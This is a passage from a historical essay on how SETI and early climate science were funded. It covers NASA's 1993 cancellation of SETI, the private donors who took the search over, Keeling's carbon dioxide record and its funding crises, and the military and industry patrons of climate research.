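NASA went on paying for small studies, which *NASA Flimflams Congress*, a critical article in Reason, described as a way of getting round the refusal. In the autumn of 1981 Proxmire moved against SETI again, with an amendment that removed all its money for 1982. But Hans Mark, a former director of NASA's Ames Research Center who had supported Billingham there, was now the agency's deputy administrator. He called a meeting of senior officials and leading scientists, who decided to put SETI back into the next request. Sagan went to see Proxmire and persuaded him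 that the research had merit, and the senator never opposed it again. Sagan also organised a petition in *Science*, in which 70 scientists from around the world said that no argument about whether aliens exist could replace a search.

Funding resumed in 1983. This is the best evidence from SETI's history that elite endorsement can win back public money, though Sagan might have achieved little without an ally near the top of NASA.

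### The 1993 cancellation

For the rest of the 1980s NASA spent roughly $1.5 million to $2.4 million a year on what it now called the Microwave Observing Project. Spending rose to $4.2 million in 1990 and $11.5 million in 1991, as engineers built the equipment for a ten-year search, and the mockery resumed. Representative Silvio Conte of Massachusetts said that anyone who wanted evidence of aliens could buy a tabloid at the supermarket for 75 cents. In *NASA Search For Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future* (1992), Veggeberg reported that Representative John Duncan of Tennessee had persuaded the House to remove the whole $13.5 million proposed for the following year. Duncan reminded his colleagues that the Associated Press had described the programme as a search for space aliens.

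A Senate subcommittee rescued NASA's SETI project, partly thanks to Senator Jake Garn, who had flown on the space shuttle. Under pressure from Congress, NASA renamed the project again, to the High Resolution Microwave Survey. It also moved the project from its life sciences division to its solar system exploration division, where it joined a programme for finding planets around other stars.

The search began on 12 October 1992, 500 years after Columbus reached the Americas, with ceremonies at radio telescopes in Puerto Rico and California. The publicity may have been a mistake, as KQED suggests that Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada, who had wanted to end SETI, may have learned of the celebration from a newspaper. He told NASA's head, Daniel Goldin, that something in the budget did not "pass the smell test". On 22 September 1993 he offered a last-minute amendment to end the programme, arguing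 that the same money would build 150 houses in Nevada. The Senate agreed, three days after Sagan had explained the search to millions of readers on the cover of *Parade* magazine. Negotiators from both houses left NASA $1 million to close the programme down. Bryan hoped this would be "the end of Martian-hunting season at the taxpayer's expense".

### Why famous supporters could not save it

Congressional staff called SETI's difficulty the "giggle factor". A politician could get into the newspapers by connecting the programme with little green men and flying saucers, and once people were laughing, its scientists struggled to bring them back to the research. This differs from what Price calls a reputation trap, in which scientists themselves avoid a subject. SETI's supporters had repaired its reputation among scientists, but that did little to improve how politicians saw it. In 1991 a panel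 of radio astronomers had called it valid and exciting science, and by 1993 most scientists who had considered it thought it worth doing.

Sagan had changed Proxmire's mind in conversation, but Bryan refused a similar conversation. The astronomer Jill Tarter, the programme's project scientist, tried for more than a year to arrange a meeting. When the senator's office telephoned, it gave such short notice that nobody from NASA could go. The programme's manager, Gary Coulter, said that every opponent he had known to hear the case had at least become neutral. He was hardly impartial, but if he was right, famous supporters could help only with politicians who would listen. They could even do harm. Kevin Kelly, a former Senate aide, told Garber that the only people who supported SETI were the elitists who worked on it.

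Garber also thinks SETI was vulnerable because it was cheap. It took less than a tenth of one per cent of NASA's budget, and its scientists were proud of building much of their own equipment. No aerospace company stood to lose a large contract, and few members of Congress had jobs in their districts at stake. NASA had just fought to save its space station, which survived by a single vote in the House, and was trying to repair the Hubble telescope's faulty optics, so it had few favours left to ask of Congress for a small programme. A large budget did not guarantee survival either. At about the same time, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator costing billions, which Garber attributes to bad management and disagreement among physicists. SETI was well run, but Bryan could still end it at almost no political risk.

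SETI also had no discipline to defend it. It used astronomers' instruments to answer a question about biology, and neither astronomers nor biologists fully accepted it as theirs. Some of the planetary scientists who inherited it in 1992 were unhappy that it came without its own money, and did not want its political troubles to spread to them. So when Bryan attacked SETI, no large group of scientists thought its own work was in danger. The founders of existential risk research used a similar breadth across disciplines as an argument for separate centres.

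### What NASA spent

Published totals for NASA's spending on SETI range from about $57 million to about $110 million. The lowest, $56.9 million for the budget years 1975 to 1993, is the sum of the figures in a table that NASA's Office of Space Science supplied to Garber. Billingham says the total was just under $78 million. His figures are higher than the table's by $1.8 million for 1990 and by about $5.3 million each for 1991 and 1992, which together account for about $12 million of the $21 million difference.

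The most likely explanation is that the table covers funding from only one office. From 1985 the office that ran NASA's tracking stations also paid for some of the engineering at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which was responsible for half the search. If Billingham included that money, his total is the better estimate of the programme's cost.

Steven Dick, formerly NASA's chief historian, gave the highest figure, about $110 million over 20 years, in Scientific American's *Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence Nets Historic Cash Infusion* (2015). He may have allowed for inflation. His figure is also close to the $108 million that NASA had planned to spend on its ten-year search. NASA never spent most of that money because Congress stopped the search after one year.

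### The donors take over

Barney Oliver had directed research at Hewlett-Packard before he joined NASA's SETI office, and he knew many of Silicon Valley's richest people. After the cancellation he asked them to fund the SETI Institute, a non-profit in California that had been a NASA contractor. Reason's *E.T., Phone Earth* reported that the institute raised $4.4 million within three months, of the $7.3 million it needed to continue until mid-1995. William Hewlett, David Packard, Gordon Moore of Intel and Paul Allen of Microsoft each gave about $1 million. NASA lent the equipment, and the institute named the revived search Project Phoenix. Most of the leading people stayed, according to *Private Money Keeps Hunt For E.T.'s Alive* (Sankaran, 1994), and Billingham joined the institute.

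This was a very pure case of selection, because the donors paid researchers to continue a search the researchers had already designed and begun. The donors still changed the search, because they had less to give than Congress. NASA had planned to examine promising stars closely and to survey the whole sky at lower sensitivity, but the institute could afford only the close examination. By 2004 Project Phoenix had observed about 800 nearby stars.

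The rescue also gave opponents of public funding an argument. SETI's supporters had said that nobody would do the work if Congress didn't pay for it, and Kelly later said that Project Phoenix had proved them wrong. In Scientific American's *NASA Should Start Funding SETI Again*, Jason Wright, an astronomer at Pennsylvania State University, complained that people assumed SETI would manage without NASA. He thought this was a mistake because donors had paid for only part of the useful work astronomers could do.

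The Allen Telescope Array in northern California depended on both private and public money. Paul Allen gave $25 million towards it in 2001, and the SETI Institute raised another $25 million. That paid for 42 of the planned 350 dishes, which began work in 2007. Running the array cost about $1.5 million a year, and research cost another $1 million a year. The institute relied for part of this on its partner, the University of California, Berkeley, whose radio astronomy laboratory had public funding. When the National Science Foundation reduced its support by 90 per cent and California made cuts of its own, the institute had to switch the array off in April 2011. A public appeal raised $200,000, the US Air Force agreed to collaborate, and the array restarted that December.

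Yuri Milner, a Russian internet investor, then offered far more than anyone before him. In July 2015 he launched Breakthrough Listen, a ten-year search with a budget of $100 million, at the Royal Society in London. Stephen Hawking, Martin Rees, Frank Drake and the writer Ann Druyan, Sagan's widow, helped to announce it (MacMahon and Czech, 2026, *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen*). Hawking and Rees were by then also lending their names to CSER in Cambridge. Milner also organised an open letter, whose signatories included the physicists Steven Weinberg and Edward Witten, according to Physics Today's *SETI gets a 100 million boost from philanthropy*. Milner already had the money, so his supporters gave the project standing, whereas Sagan had collected signatures to persuade a government to pay. The $100 million was a pledge, however, and Wright said a few years later that actual spending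 had been far lower.

In 2023 the SETI Institute received $200 million from a late benefactor, according to *Spending the SETI Institute's $200 Million Gift* (Cooper, Patane and Chokali, 2023). Tarter had said in 2012 that her first goal was a reliable $2 million a year for the institute's search. Spending 4 per cent of the gift each year would provide $8 million, but six research divisions would have to share it.

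### Where the searches stand in 2026

Breakthrough Listen was still observing in November 2026, sixteen months after its original ten years ended. It was using ten telescopes on four continents, according to Supercluster's *What Has SETI’s Breakthrough Listen Achieved After 10 Years?*. It has found no aliens. When someone asked Milner in 2015 what would happen if it found none, he replied that it would be a good conversation to have in ten years. He also said the project could "go on forever", according to Inside Philanthropy's *No Aliens Yet, but Breakthrough Listen is Still Fascinating Philanthropy*. That is encouraging, but it doesn't commit him to keep funding the project.

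The Allen Telescope Array has 28 working dishes, 8 per cent of the number originally planned, but it is conducting its largest survey so far. *A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point* (Gerrard and Sheikh, 2026) describes the survey, in which the array points directly away from the Sun. Astronomers living in that direction could see the Earth cross the Sun's face once a year and might choose that moment to send a signal. The survey has covered about 12 per cent of its intended area and found ten positions worth observing again. According to *AI agents now steer SETI's telescope hunt for alien signals* (Rojas, 2026), Breakthrough Listen and the SETI Institute now also use AI agents to steer the array and process its data from a single written request.

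NASA has had no SETI programme of its own since 1994, though it has awarded a few small grants.

### What each patron changed

NASA paid for receivers that could divide the radio spectrum into millions of narrow channels, and Allen paid for a telescope that SETI researchers could use every day. Milner's team built recorders for existing telescopes and bought observing time on them, including about $2 million worth a year at Green Bank, according to AUI's *Green Bank Telescope Joins “Breakthrough Listen”*. Green Bank was then at risk of losing all its National Science Foundation funding, so Milner's money helped keep open a telescope that other astronomers needed. This gave astronomers who had feared that SETI would compete with them for funds a practical reason to welcome it.

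Since 2023 Breakthrough Listen has worked mainly by copying data while other astronomers observe. It has made more than 1.2 million usable observations this way on South Africa's MeerKAT telescope. The method costs little and interrupts nobody, but other astronomers' projects largely determine where the telescope points.

Milner's hopes do not seem to have affected what his researchers reported. Their most promising candidate was a signal that the Parkes telescope in Australia recorded while pointing at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. It passed every test the team then had, but they devised more, found similar signals when the telescope was pointing elsewhere, and concluded that the source was human. A patron who wanted good news could hardly have overruled them, because other astronomers had access to the data and the tests.

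Donors did less for careers in SETI. In *An interview with alien hunter Jill Tarter*, Tarter told the journalist Nadia Drake, Frank Drake's daughter, that talented young people needed more certainty that they could make a living from SETI without "risking everything". The National Science Foundation was little help, because its reviewers objected that SETI researchers could not promise a breakthrough within a three-year grant. When Milner launched his programme in 2015, The Space Review reported that astronomers would still need to mix SETI with standard research, since people who produce no results don't get pay rises.

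The cancellation also affected what scientists could write in grant proposals. Tarter said that SETI became "the four-letter S-word" at NASA headquarters, and that from 1993 the National Science Foundation's call for proposals explicitly excluded it. Lamar Smith, a Republican congressman from Texas, later helped remove that ban. At about the same time, Alan Stern, near the end of his term as NASA's head of science, changed the agency's call to allow proposals on "technosignatures".

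A technosignature is any sign of technology that astronomers could detect from a distance, such as a radio signal, industrial pollution in a planet's atmosphere or a space probe. The word matches "biosignature", a sign of life of any kind, which NASA was already spending heavily to look for. *Technologies of Perception* (Webb, 2020), an MIT doctoral thesis, traces both searches to the late 1950s, when American scientists first had the technology to test for life elsewhere. Exobiologists looked for places that might harbour microbes, while radio astronomers listened for signals from intelligent life, and only the radio astronomers lost their public money in 1993.

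After the new word was introduced, NASA still stated in its 2015 astrobiology strategy that "traditional SETI is not part of astrobiology". Wright objected that no law prevented NASA from funding SETI, although the summary above his article cited a 1993 law as the obstacle. NASA has since changed its public language. In 2003, in its page about the history of SETI, it expressed an interest in astrobiology and in whether we are alone. It now says it is interested in "astrobiology and technosignatures".

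The word "technosignatures" probably helped because it connected SETI with research that NASA now wanted to fund. NASA had already tried a name that did not mention aliens, the High Resolution Microwave Survey, but Bryan ended that program within a year of its launch. By the time of "technosignatures", astronomy had changed. In 1993 nobody had found a planet orbiting another Sun-like star, and twenty years later astronomers had confirmed more than 800 planets beyond the solar system.

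### SETI in universities

Donors kept the search alive but did not give it an ordinary place in universities, although SETI has been in universities all along. Ohio State University searched from 1973 to 1995, Paul Horowitz built a series of instruments at Harvard, and researchers at Berkeley have searched since about 1980. Berkeley now has a SETI Research Center, and Breakthrough Initiatives' *Listen Leaders* includes its director, Andrew Siemion. Wright directs a centre for the subject at Pennsylvania State. Breakthrough Listen also has researchers in Oxford's physics department, and staff at the Future of Humanity Institute once hoped to find a similar home at Oxford.

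Most senior SETI researchers have held their university posts as astronomers or physicists. Drake was a professor of astronomy at Cornell and later a dean at Santa Cruz, and Wright is a professor of astronomy and astrophysics. If every donor withdrew, a professor like Wright would still have a job, but a researcher whose salary came from Milner might not. The Oliver Chair, which Tarter held and Siemion holds now, belongs to the SETI Institute, not to a university. Wright, arguing for public money, wrote that the field had only a handful of practitioners and almost no way of training more. He had reason to make the situation look bleak, but the small number of dedicated posts supports his claim.

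The growth of astrobiology suggests that universities were not the main obstacle to SETI. NASA started a formal astrobiology programme in 1996 and two years later created an institute that grew to more than 700 scientists and academics at 15 sites. Their question was nearly as speculative as SETI's, and they had found no life elsewhere either, but they had regular public grants.

The SETI Institute has benefited from that growth. Christopher Chyba, then one of its scientists, told Congress in *Written Testimony of Christopher F. Chyba* that its centre for the study of life in the universe had about 25 scientists. Oliver had left the institute a large sum when he died in 1995, and it used part of the money to set up its astrobiology work. The SETI Institute (2025) listed an interstellar comet, a new moon of Uranus and possible biosignatures on a distant planet among the highlights of its year.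 It had also worked on communicating with whales.

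## Early climate science: paid for by patrons with other aims

SETI's supporters openly asked Congress for money to look for aliens, and Congress refused. Climate scientists in the 1950s seldom asked for money to study climate change, because hardly anyone would have given it. They relied mostly on money meant for other purposes to discover that coal and oil were changing the atmosphere. This money came from the Navy, the nuclear weapons programme, the Weather Bureau and, for two years, a foundation backed by car and oil companies.

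### Why the Weather Bureau neglected climate

The US Weather Bureau was the obvious patron for climate science. It spent large and growing sums on observing the atmosphere, but mostly to serve aviation, and pilots wanted forecasts for the next day. Its staff seldom used the data for research, and its few climatologists compiled averages. Most scientists thought of climate as the fixed background to the weather, which left climatologists little else to do. According to the historian Spencer Weart in the American Institute of Physics' *Government* (2026), the most important work on the greenhouse effect in the first half of the century came from Guy Callendar, a British engineer who did it in his spare time.

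In 1953 a government committee warned that the bureau's research had suffered a "slow, almost lingering death". The bureau appointed a new head of climatology, Helmut Landsberg, who enlarged the group and improved its morale. Four years later, according to another report, most of the bureau's climatologists still did little more than housekeeping.

### What the armed services wanted to know

The US Navy decided in 1945 to pay for basic research, and the other services soon followed. Navy officers had seen what radar and the atomic bomb did in the war and could not guess which science would produce the next such weapon. They also wanted to be on good terms with able scientists in case of another emergency, so the Office of Naval Research often let scientists choose their own questions.

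Earth scientists received more of this money than anyone except physicists. Doel (2024) explains in *Cold War and Earth Sciences* that the main weapons of the early Cold War were long-range bombers, submarines and guided missiles, which all travelled through the air or the sea. Commanders therefore needed to understand winds, currents, gravity and the upper atmosphere. Naomi Oreskes has argued that the Navy's interest left lasting gaps in oceanography. It also led to protests in the 1990s, over experiments with underwater sound. But few oceanographers of the 1950s could have worked on the scale they did without the Navy's ships.

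Military money could end up supporting climate research, as it did for the physicist Gilbert Plass. Heat-seeking missiles detect infrared radiation, which the air partly absorbs, so the military needed to know how much gets through. Plass worked on these calculations at Johns Hopkins University, alongside an experimental group funded by the Office of Naval Research. While reading more widely, he found an old, discredited theory that changes in carbon dioxide had caused the ice ages. Because carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, he could test the theory with much the same methods. He continued on a computer at the University of Michigan, again with Navy money, and then moved to the aircraft company Lockheed, where he worked on weapons by day and wrote up his greenhouse results in the evenings. He published them in 1956, reviving the theory.

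The Navy also paid for studies of how deep and shallow water mix, partly because it was considering dumping radioactive waste in the deep ocean. They also helped show how much carbon dioxide the sea could absorb. The US Army built a base under the Greenland ice, partly as cover for a plan to hide nuclear missiles there, and scientists at the base drilled ice cores that preserved a record of past climates.

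The mathematician John von Neumann, an expert on nuclear bombs, used early computers to forecast the weather, with support from the Army, the Air Force and the Navy. He told the Office of Naval Research that he also hoped to calculate the circulation of the whole atmosphere, which might show how to change a region's climate deliberately. Denton's *Ecological Militarism* describes his proposal to spread dark colouring on the polar ice sheets so that they would absorb more sunlight, melt and flood enemy coasts, which would also have done drastic harm to North America. Later scientists used descendants of his models to calculate the unintended effects of carbon dioxide on the climate.

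Officers noticed that the Arctic was warming. In 1947 a secret Pentagon briefing treated melting polar ice as a national security matter because it would help Soviet shipping and farming. But most people thought the warming was natural, and that carbon dioxide would take centuries to change the climate, if it ever did. Weart concludes that the military had "bought an answer to a question it had never thought to ask". He also estimates that about half the support for American non-military research in this period had nothing to do with the Cold War. Much of that half was the salaries and laboratory space that universities gave their professors.

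### Smog money for carbon dioxide

In 1954, Charles David Keeling, a postdoctoral researcher at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), wanted to find out what controls the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. His research director, Samuel Epstein, looked for money from people worried about smog.

Epstein applied to the Southern California Air Pollution Foundation, which Los Angeles business and civic leaders had set up the year before. He proposed measuring carbon isotopes, forms of the element that differ in weight, in air samples. Carbon from coal and oil has relatively little carbon-13 and almost no carbon-14, which decays over time. The measurements might therefore show how much of the carbon in the air came from fuel, and help to decide whether cars or backyard rubbish fires were causing the smog. Epstein admitted that help with the smog problem was "not assured". He added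 that the changing amount of carbon dioxide might affect the climate and "ultimately prove of considerable significance to civilization".

The foundation gave Caltech $13,814. Its trustees approved the research on 16 November 1954, according to Climate Files, an online collection of documents. *New Evidence Reveals Fossil Fuel Industry Sponsored Climate Science in 1954* (DeSmog, 2024), by the researcher Rebecca John, uses papers from several archives to show where the foundation's money came from. Eighteen car companies contributed, and a 1959 government memo also listed the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, among the major contributors. The president of Union Oil was a founding trustee. An official of the petroleum institute joined the foundation's technical committee in August 1955, four months before the foundation extended Keeling's grant for a year.

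These documents are good evidence that industry money supported Keeling's early work and that people close to the oil industry were warned about the climate in 1954, but much weaker evidence of what the industry wanted or understood. Nobody knows how carefully the trustees read the proposal. The foundation had about 150 donors, including banks and department stores, and Keeling's first grant was about 1 per cent of its $1.25 million fund for smog research. John found nothing to suggest that the foundation cared about carbon dioxide for its own sake, and Weart doubts that Epstein's remark about civilisation affected its decision. Keeling also had support from an Atomic Energy Commission contract at the time.

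Keeling was already doing the work he wanted to do, so the patron didn't steer his research. Epstein had described the work in terms that suited the patron, and the patron accepted the uncertainty. When the project ended in October 1956, Epstein asked to spend the remaining $9,000 on equipment better suited to studying the air of Los Angeles.

Keeling had by then spent eighteen months collecting air day and night from forests, deserts and mountains. Wherever he went, clean afternoon air held about 310 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Scandinavian scientists at 15 stations had found values that changed from day to day, and one expert had called a reliable estimate "almost hopeless". Keeling had shown that a stable background level existed, so it was possible to find out whether it was rising.

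### A temporary job on Mauna Loa

Some 60,000 scientists from 67 countries studied the Earth together during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. Governments paid for the work partly out of idealism and partly to get military information. Carbon dioxide was a low priority, but the American planners had enough money to spend a little on it. Roger Revelle, director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, and the chemist Hans Suess persuaded them to measure the gas in both air and sea.

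Revelle hired Keeling for the work but wanted broad surveys, repeated every decade or so. Harry Wexler, the Weather Bureau's head of research, suggested continuous measurements at a new weather observatory on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. Keeling took the job with Revelle but stayed in touch with Wexler, so he was able to make the continuous measurements as well. These mattered, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Keeling Curve Lessons*, because with only one reading every ten or twenty years, a sceptic could reasonably have asked whether the instruments had changed or the rise was a chance fluctuation.

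Keeling needed very precise instruments. In the first ten years, the carbon dioxide level at Mauna Loa rose from about 313 to 320 parts per million, or roughly 0.7 a year, so to see a single year's rise he had to detect a change of about one part in 450. He used infrared analysers that manufacturers had developed to monitor industrial processes. Most of his seniors thought them needlessly expensive, but Wexler found the money. The armed services had helped build the road up the volcano, and the Navy ran the base in Antarctica where Keeling placed a second instrument.

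When the money ran low in November 1958, Suess asked Revelle to give Keeling about $10,000 that the programme had set aside for Suess's own research, and turned to the Atomic Energy Commission to support his laboratory instead. Weart says in *Money for Keeling* (American Institute of Physics, 2024) that officials of that time could hand out money "like Renaissance Princes" to scientists they trusted. Large unrestricted gifts later gave the directors of existential risk institutes some of the same freedom, though the University of Oxford would not let its institute spend the money.

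In 1960 Keeling reported that the background level of carbon dioxide was rising, at about the rate Revelle had calculated would follow if the oceans were not absorbing all industrial emissions.

### Three decades of funding crises

The discovery did not secure his funding, and about once a decade somebody tried to stop or take over the measurements.

| When | What threatened the record | What kept it going |
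|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Money from the International Geophysical Year ran low | Suess gave up part of his own allocation |
| 1963–64 | Congress cut science budgets, and the Weather Bureau stopped funding work unrelated to forecasts | The National Science Foundation (NSF) found some money after a gap in the measurements |
| Early 1970s | Budget cuts threatened the Mauna Loa observatory | The new National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) took over the station in 1973 |
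| Early 1981 | The NSF planned to end its support, and NOAA wanted to run the measurements without Keeling | The Department of Energy agreed to pay after an appeal by the director of Scripps |
| Later in 1981 | The Reagan administration planned to end the department's funding | Congressional hearings led by Representative Al Gore embarrassed the administration |

Keeling's programme needed little money, about $100,000 a year in the early 1960s and barely $200,000 later. Part of the trouble was that Keeling was demanding, and some officials wanted the measurements without him. The larger difficulty was that his work did not look like research. The NSF wanted striking new results, while Keeling was adding to the same record each year. Its officials asked him to separate his "basic research" from his "routine monitoring" so that another agency could pay for the monitoring, but he did not reply.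 At one stage his funders required him to make two discoveries a year from the record.

The NSF turned SETI researchers down for the opposite reason, that they could not promise a breakthrough within three years. Keeling could promise a result every year, but reviewers found it dull. His case also complicates Currie's argument that science needs more creative searching. Even his first discovery, an unexpected background level, came from measuring more accurately than earlier researchers had. After that, the record was valuable because he kept taking the same careful measurements for decades.

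Officials repeatedly found money for Charles David Keeling under budget headings that had little to do with the greenhouse effect. NOAA paid for the work at Mauna Loa from a budget for "inadvertent climate modification", through a unit whose predecessor had tracked fallout from bomb tests. In 1982 he received an unexpected grant from a research institute funded by the electricity industry.

### How separate disciplines came together

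To predict global warming, scientists needed to know how much carbon dioxide people would emit, how much of it would stay in the air, and how much the Earth would warm as a result. Chemists and oceanographers studied the second question, and meteorologists with computers studied the third. In 1993 the political scientists David Hart and David Victor traced these two lines of research, on the carbon cycle and on models of the atmosphere, from 1957 to 1974. For much of that time, the two lines had different researchers and different patrons.

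Scientists from different disciplines worked together in the International Geophysical Year without leaving their own fields. An oceanographer, a chemist, a meteorologist and a geochemist set up the carbon dioxide programme together while keeping their own jobs. Participating countries sent their observations to shared data centres. Keeling's laboratory later set the standards for measuring air samples from around the world, so scientists could compare a reading from Antarctica with one from Hawaii and use each other's data without agreeing on much else.

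A defence programme also paid for climate research in the 1970s. In March 1971 the Soviet Union set off three underground nuclear explosions to test whether it could dig canals that way and turn rivers south. The Wire reports that the tests alarmed the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, whose director, Stephen Lukasik, feared that diverting river water from the Arctic Ocean might change the world's climate. The agency set up a research programme called Nile Blue with $3 million. Its manager, the meteorologist John Perry, had it declassified so that university scientists would join.

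A colleague pointed out that nobody could test a climate model without knowing about past climates, so Perry also had to spend $400,000 on that subject, which he knew nothing about. He telephoned specialists and told them "you don't know me, but I want to give you a lot of money". The programme brought modellers together with experts on past climates and on radiation. Warren Wiscombe, an applied mathematician who became a climate scientist through the programme, recalled that there had been "brick walls" between these fields. The programme also rescued climate modelling at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation whose NSF funding was about to end.

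The US government had supported Keeling since the 1950s, which The Wire overlooks when it calls Nile Blue the first US government research on climate change. Nile Blue's participants may also exaggerate its importance. But it brought the disciplines together around a definite task, checking models against records, and the NSF and NOAA took over the work when it ended in 1976.

### What eminent supporters achieved

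Revelle was the first great advocate of carbon dioxide research in Washington. He had made his name in oceanography, and by the late 1950s he was telling officials, journalists and a congressional committee that humanity was carrying out a vast experiment on the atmosphere. Hart (1992), in *Strategies of Research Policy Advocacy*, describes him and his allies as entrepreneurs who looked for politicians with a reason to support their research. Hart identifies three strategies and thinks none was particularly successful.

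The scientists first tried to create institutions they would control. In 1960 Congress established the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, which a group of 14 universities ran. Federal spending on meteorological research rose sixfold between 1958 and 1967, but then barely kept ahead of inflation for two decades. The scientists also took sides in disputes between agencies over weather modification, in return for support for their own research. Denton describes how the military seeded clouds over Vietnam and Laos to wash out enemy roads, and over India to end a drought, without showing that the seeding worked. This made weather modification a doubtful source of support for the scientists, even though it attracted money.

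Around 1970 they began to present carbon dioxide as an environmental problem. Officials created a budget category called "Global Monitoring of Climatic Change", and its funding doubled twice between 1971 and 1975. Hart's verdict seems too harsh here, since this money rescued Mauna Loa, although the growth stopped after 1975. Endorsement alone had done less. In 1965 a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee recommended measuring carbon dioxide for at least several decades, but within five years Keeling was facing cuts again.

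Some supporters of early climate research had their own reasons for backing it. In 1977 David Slade, an official in the government's energy research agency, set up a study group on carbon dioxide under Alvin Weinberg, a veteran of the nuclear energy programme. Weinberg wanted more nuclear power, the main alternative to coal and oil, and became a strong supporter of greenhouse research. Slade's budget had doubled three times by 1980, but it also drew the attention of people looking for cuts. The Reagan administration removed Slade and ended most of his programme.

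The most influential endorsement came in 1979, when the White House asked the National Academy of Sciences how seriously to take the models. Nine scientists met for a few days under Jule Charney, a meteorologist who had worked with von Neumann on the first computer forecasts. They compared the results of two modelling groups, looked for physical processes that might make both wrong, and found none big enough to cancel the warming. They estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth by about 3°C, with a probable range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. A history prepared for Open Philanthropy calls their report the first to state clearly that climate change was a policy problem.

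Each doubling of carbon dioxide eventually causes about the same warming, *S*, so a rise in concentration from *C*₀ to *C* eventually causes warming of about *S* × log₂(*C*/*C*₀). Carbon dioxide rose from about 315 parts per million in 1958 to 400 in 2013, which is about a third of a doubling on this scale. If *S* is 3°C, that rise alone would eventually cause about 1°C of warming, and the panel's range for *S* gives 0.5 to 1.6°C. Observers would need decades to narrow that range, because the oceans warm slowly and other gases and particles also affect the temperature.

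Charney's panel gave the subject credibility in a different way from the physicists who endorsed CSER or SETI. Its members were mostly experts on the atmosphere and oceans, and they spent their time looking for mistakes. People paid attention to the report because of the Academy's name, but it also gave an estimate and a margin of error that other scientists could challenge.

Even so, eminent committees could disagree about the implications. In 1983 an Academy committee expressed concern about carbon dioxide, but not alarm. Its chairman was William Nierenberg, the physicist who directed Scripps and had saved Keeling's funding two years before. Some historians later accused him of playing down the danger. In *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy*, Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel (2010) argue in reply that the whole committee agreed on the conclusions and that these matched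 scientific opinion at the time. The first author is the chairman's son, so he has a personal interest in the question.

### The Climatic Research Unit at East Anglia

Keeling had an established oceanographic institution behind him. The Climatic Research Unit, which opened at the University of East Anglia in 1972, was much closer in form to the existential risk institutes. It began with its founder, the climatologist Hubert Lamb, and four researchers, and it depended on outside money. Its first sponsors included BP, Shell and the Nuffield Foundation, and the Rockefeller Foundation also gave early support. The university credits the Wolfson Foundation with helping to establish it. People assumed it might last only ten years, according to *Fifty years of the Climatic Research Unit*.

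Lamb had spent years arguing against the belief that climate hardly changes. *The History of the Climatic Research Unit (CRU)* (2011) says that in the 1960s the scientific establishment generally treated climate as constant for practical purposes. Lamb distrusted computer models and wanted to use old weather diaries, ships' logs and harvest records to reconstruct the climates of past centuries for as much of the world as possible. Quadrant (2015), an Australian magazine sympathetic to climate sceptics, reports that by 1972 he was worried that scientists were neglecting natural changes because they were preoccupied with those caused by humans. The magazine has an obvious reason to stress this, but the claim fits the unit's early programme.

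Oil companies might well have preferred research on natural climate change to research on the effects of burning oil. But Lamb had been writing about natural changes since at least 1959, long before they sponsored him, so if this preference mattered at all, it affected their decision to fund him. Companies drilling in the North Sea may also have had a practical interest in how stormy it could get.

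The sponsors did not stop the unit from changing direction. Lamb retired in the late 1970s, and the unit expanded and turned towards human-caused warming, partly because of its own findings. It became best known for its record of global temperatures. One of its scientists said in an interview for the University of Sheffield's *Climatic Research Unit* that the unit had taken some money from both an environmental charity and oil companies, and that "you give them what you find". Scientists can be expected to say this about their own work, so the temperature record, which did not suit the oil companies, is better evidence.

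The unit also had a more suitable host than the Future of Humanity Institute did. Its School of Environmental Sciences already combined several disciplines and had students who wanted to learn about climate. According to the University of East Anglia's *About the Climatic Research Unit*, the unit now has about fifteen researchers and students, teaches on a master's course and trains doctoral students. This arrangement gave the school a reason to want the unit there, though it did not make the unit rich. The Future of Humanity Institute was hosted by Oxford's philosophy faculty, which had to process contracts for biologists and programmers whose subjects it did not teach.

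### Did relying on consensus limit what scientists could achieve?

By the 1980s climate scientists had far more authority than existential risk researchers have ever had. The historian Joshua Howe, in *Behind the Curve*, thinks they used it badly. They put science first, expecting more and better knowledge to lead politicians to act, and won more research money but little reduction in emissions. Lydgate's profile of Howe, also titled *Behind the Curve*, explains his argument that ordinary people cannot notice warming that takes decades, so they must depend on scientists, most of whom were uneasy about arguing for a policy.

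Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, wrote a popular book in 1976, appeared on Johnny Carson's television show and nearly lost his job. In 1981 James Hansen of NASA published a model with alarming results, and the Reagan administration cut his funding. Scientists hoped they would be safer and more persuasive if they all agreed in public. Howe thinks this made them easy to attack, since a few dissenters were enough to make the agreement look doubtful. The public then argued about the science instead of discussing what to do.

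The history of the issue gives some support to a more favourable view. Demeritt (2001), in *The Construction of Global Warming*, points out how quickly global warming grew from an obscure technical concern into a subject of international regulation. Scientists issued one of the first widely publicised warnings at a 1985 conference in Villach, Austria, and the Kyoto Protocol followed twelve years later. The political scientist Ann Keller (2009) studied congressional hearings on acid rain and climate change and found that presidents and senators relied heavily on scientists to define environmental problems. On her account, politicians let scientists act as advocates while an issue is new and become less tolerant of this later. Scientists may therefore have achieved about as much as their authority allowed by getting politicians to consider the issue at all.

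Howe's case also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Emissions kept rising, but might have risen faster without the scientists' warnings. Thirty-five years after the smog foundation received Epstein's proposal, the American Petroleum Institute and several of the foundation's other supporters joined a multi-million-dollar campaign against climate policy. They had money at stake, and would probably have attacked a moral argument, such as fairness to future generations, as readily as a scientific one. Howe is more convincing about the weakness of consensus, which Demeritt also thinks made the politics of climate change brittle. In 1988 Hansen told Congress he was 99 per cent confident that the warming was real. Other scientists criticised him for overstating the case, according to Rorotoko, a website where authors discuss their books.

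### Why no single patron could end the research

Keeling's measurements survived when NASA's SETI programme did not, partly because they had more patrons. Both projects cost little and lacked powerful defenders. Suppose three agencies each have a 1 in 5 chance of withdrawing in a given year, and any one of them could keep a project going alone. If they decide independently, the chance that all three withdraw that year is 1 in 125, compared with 1 in 5 for a project with a single patron.

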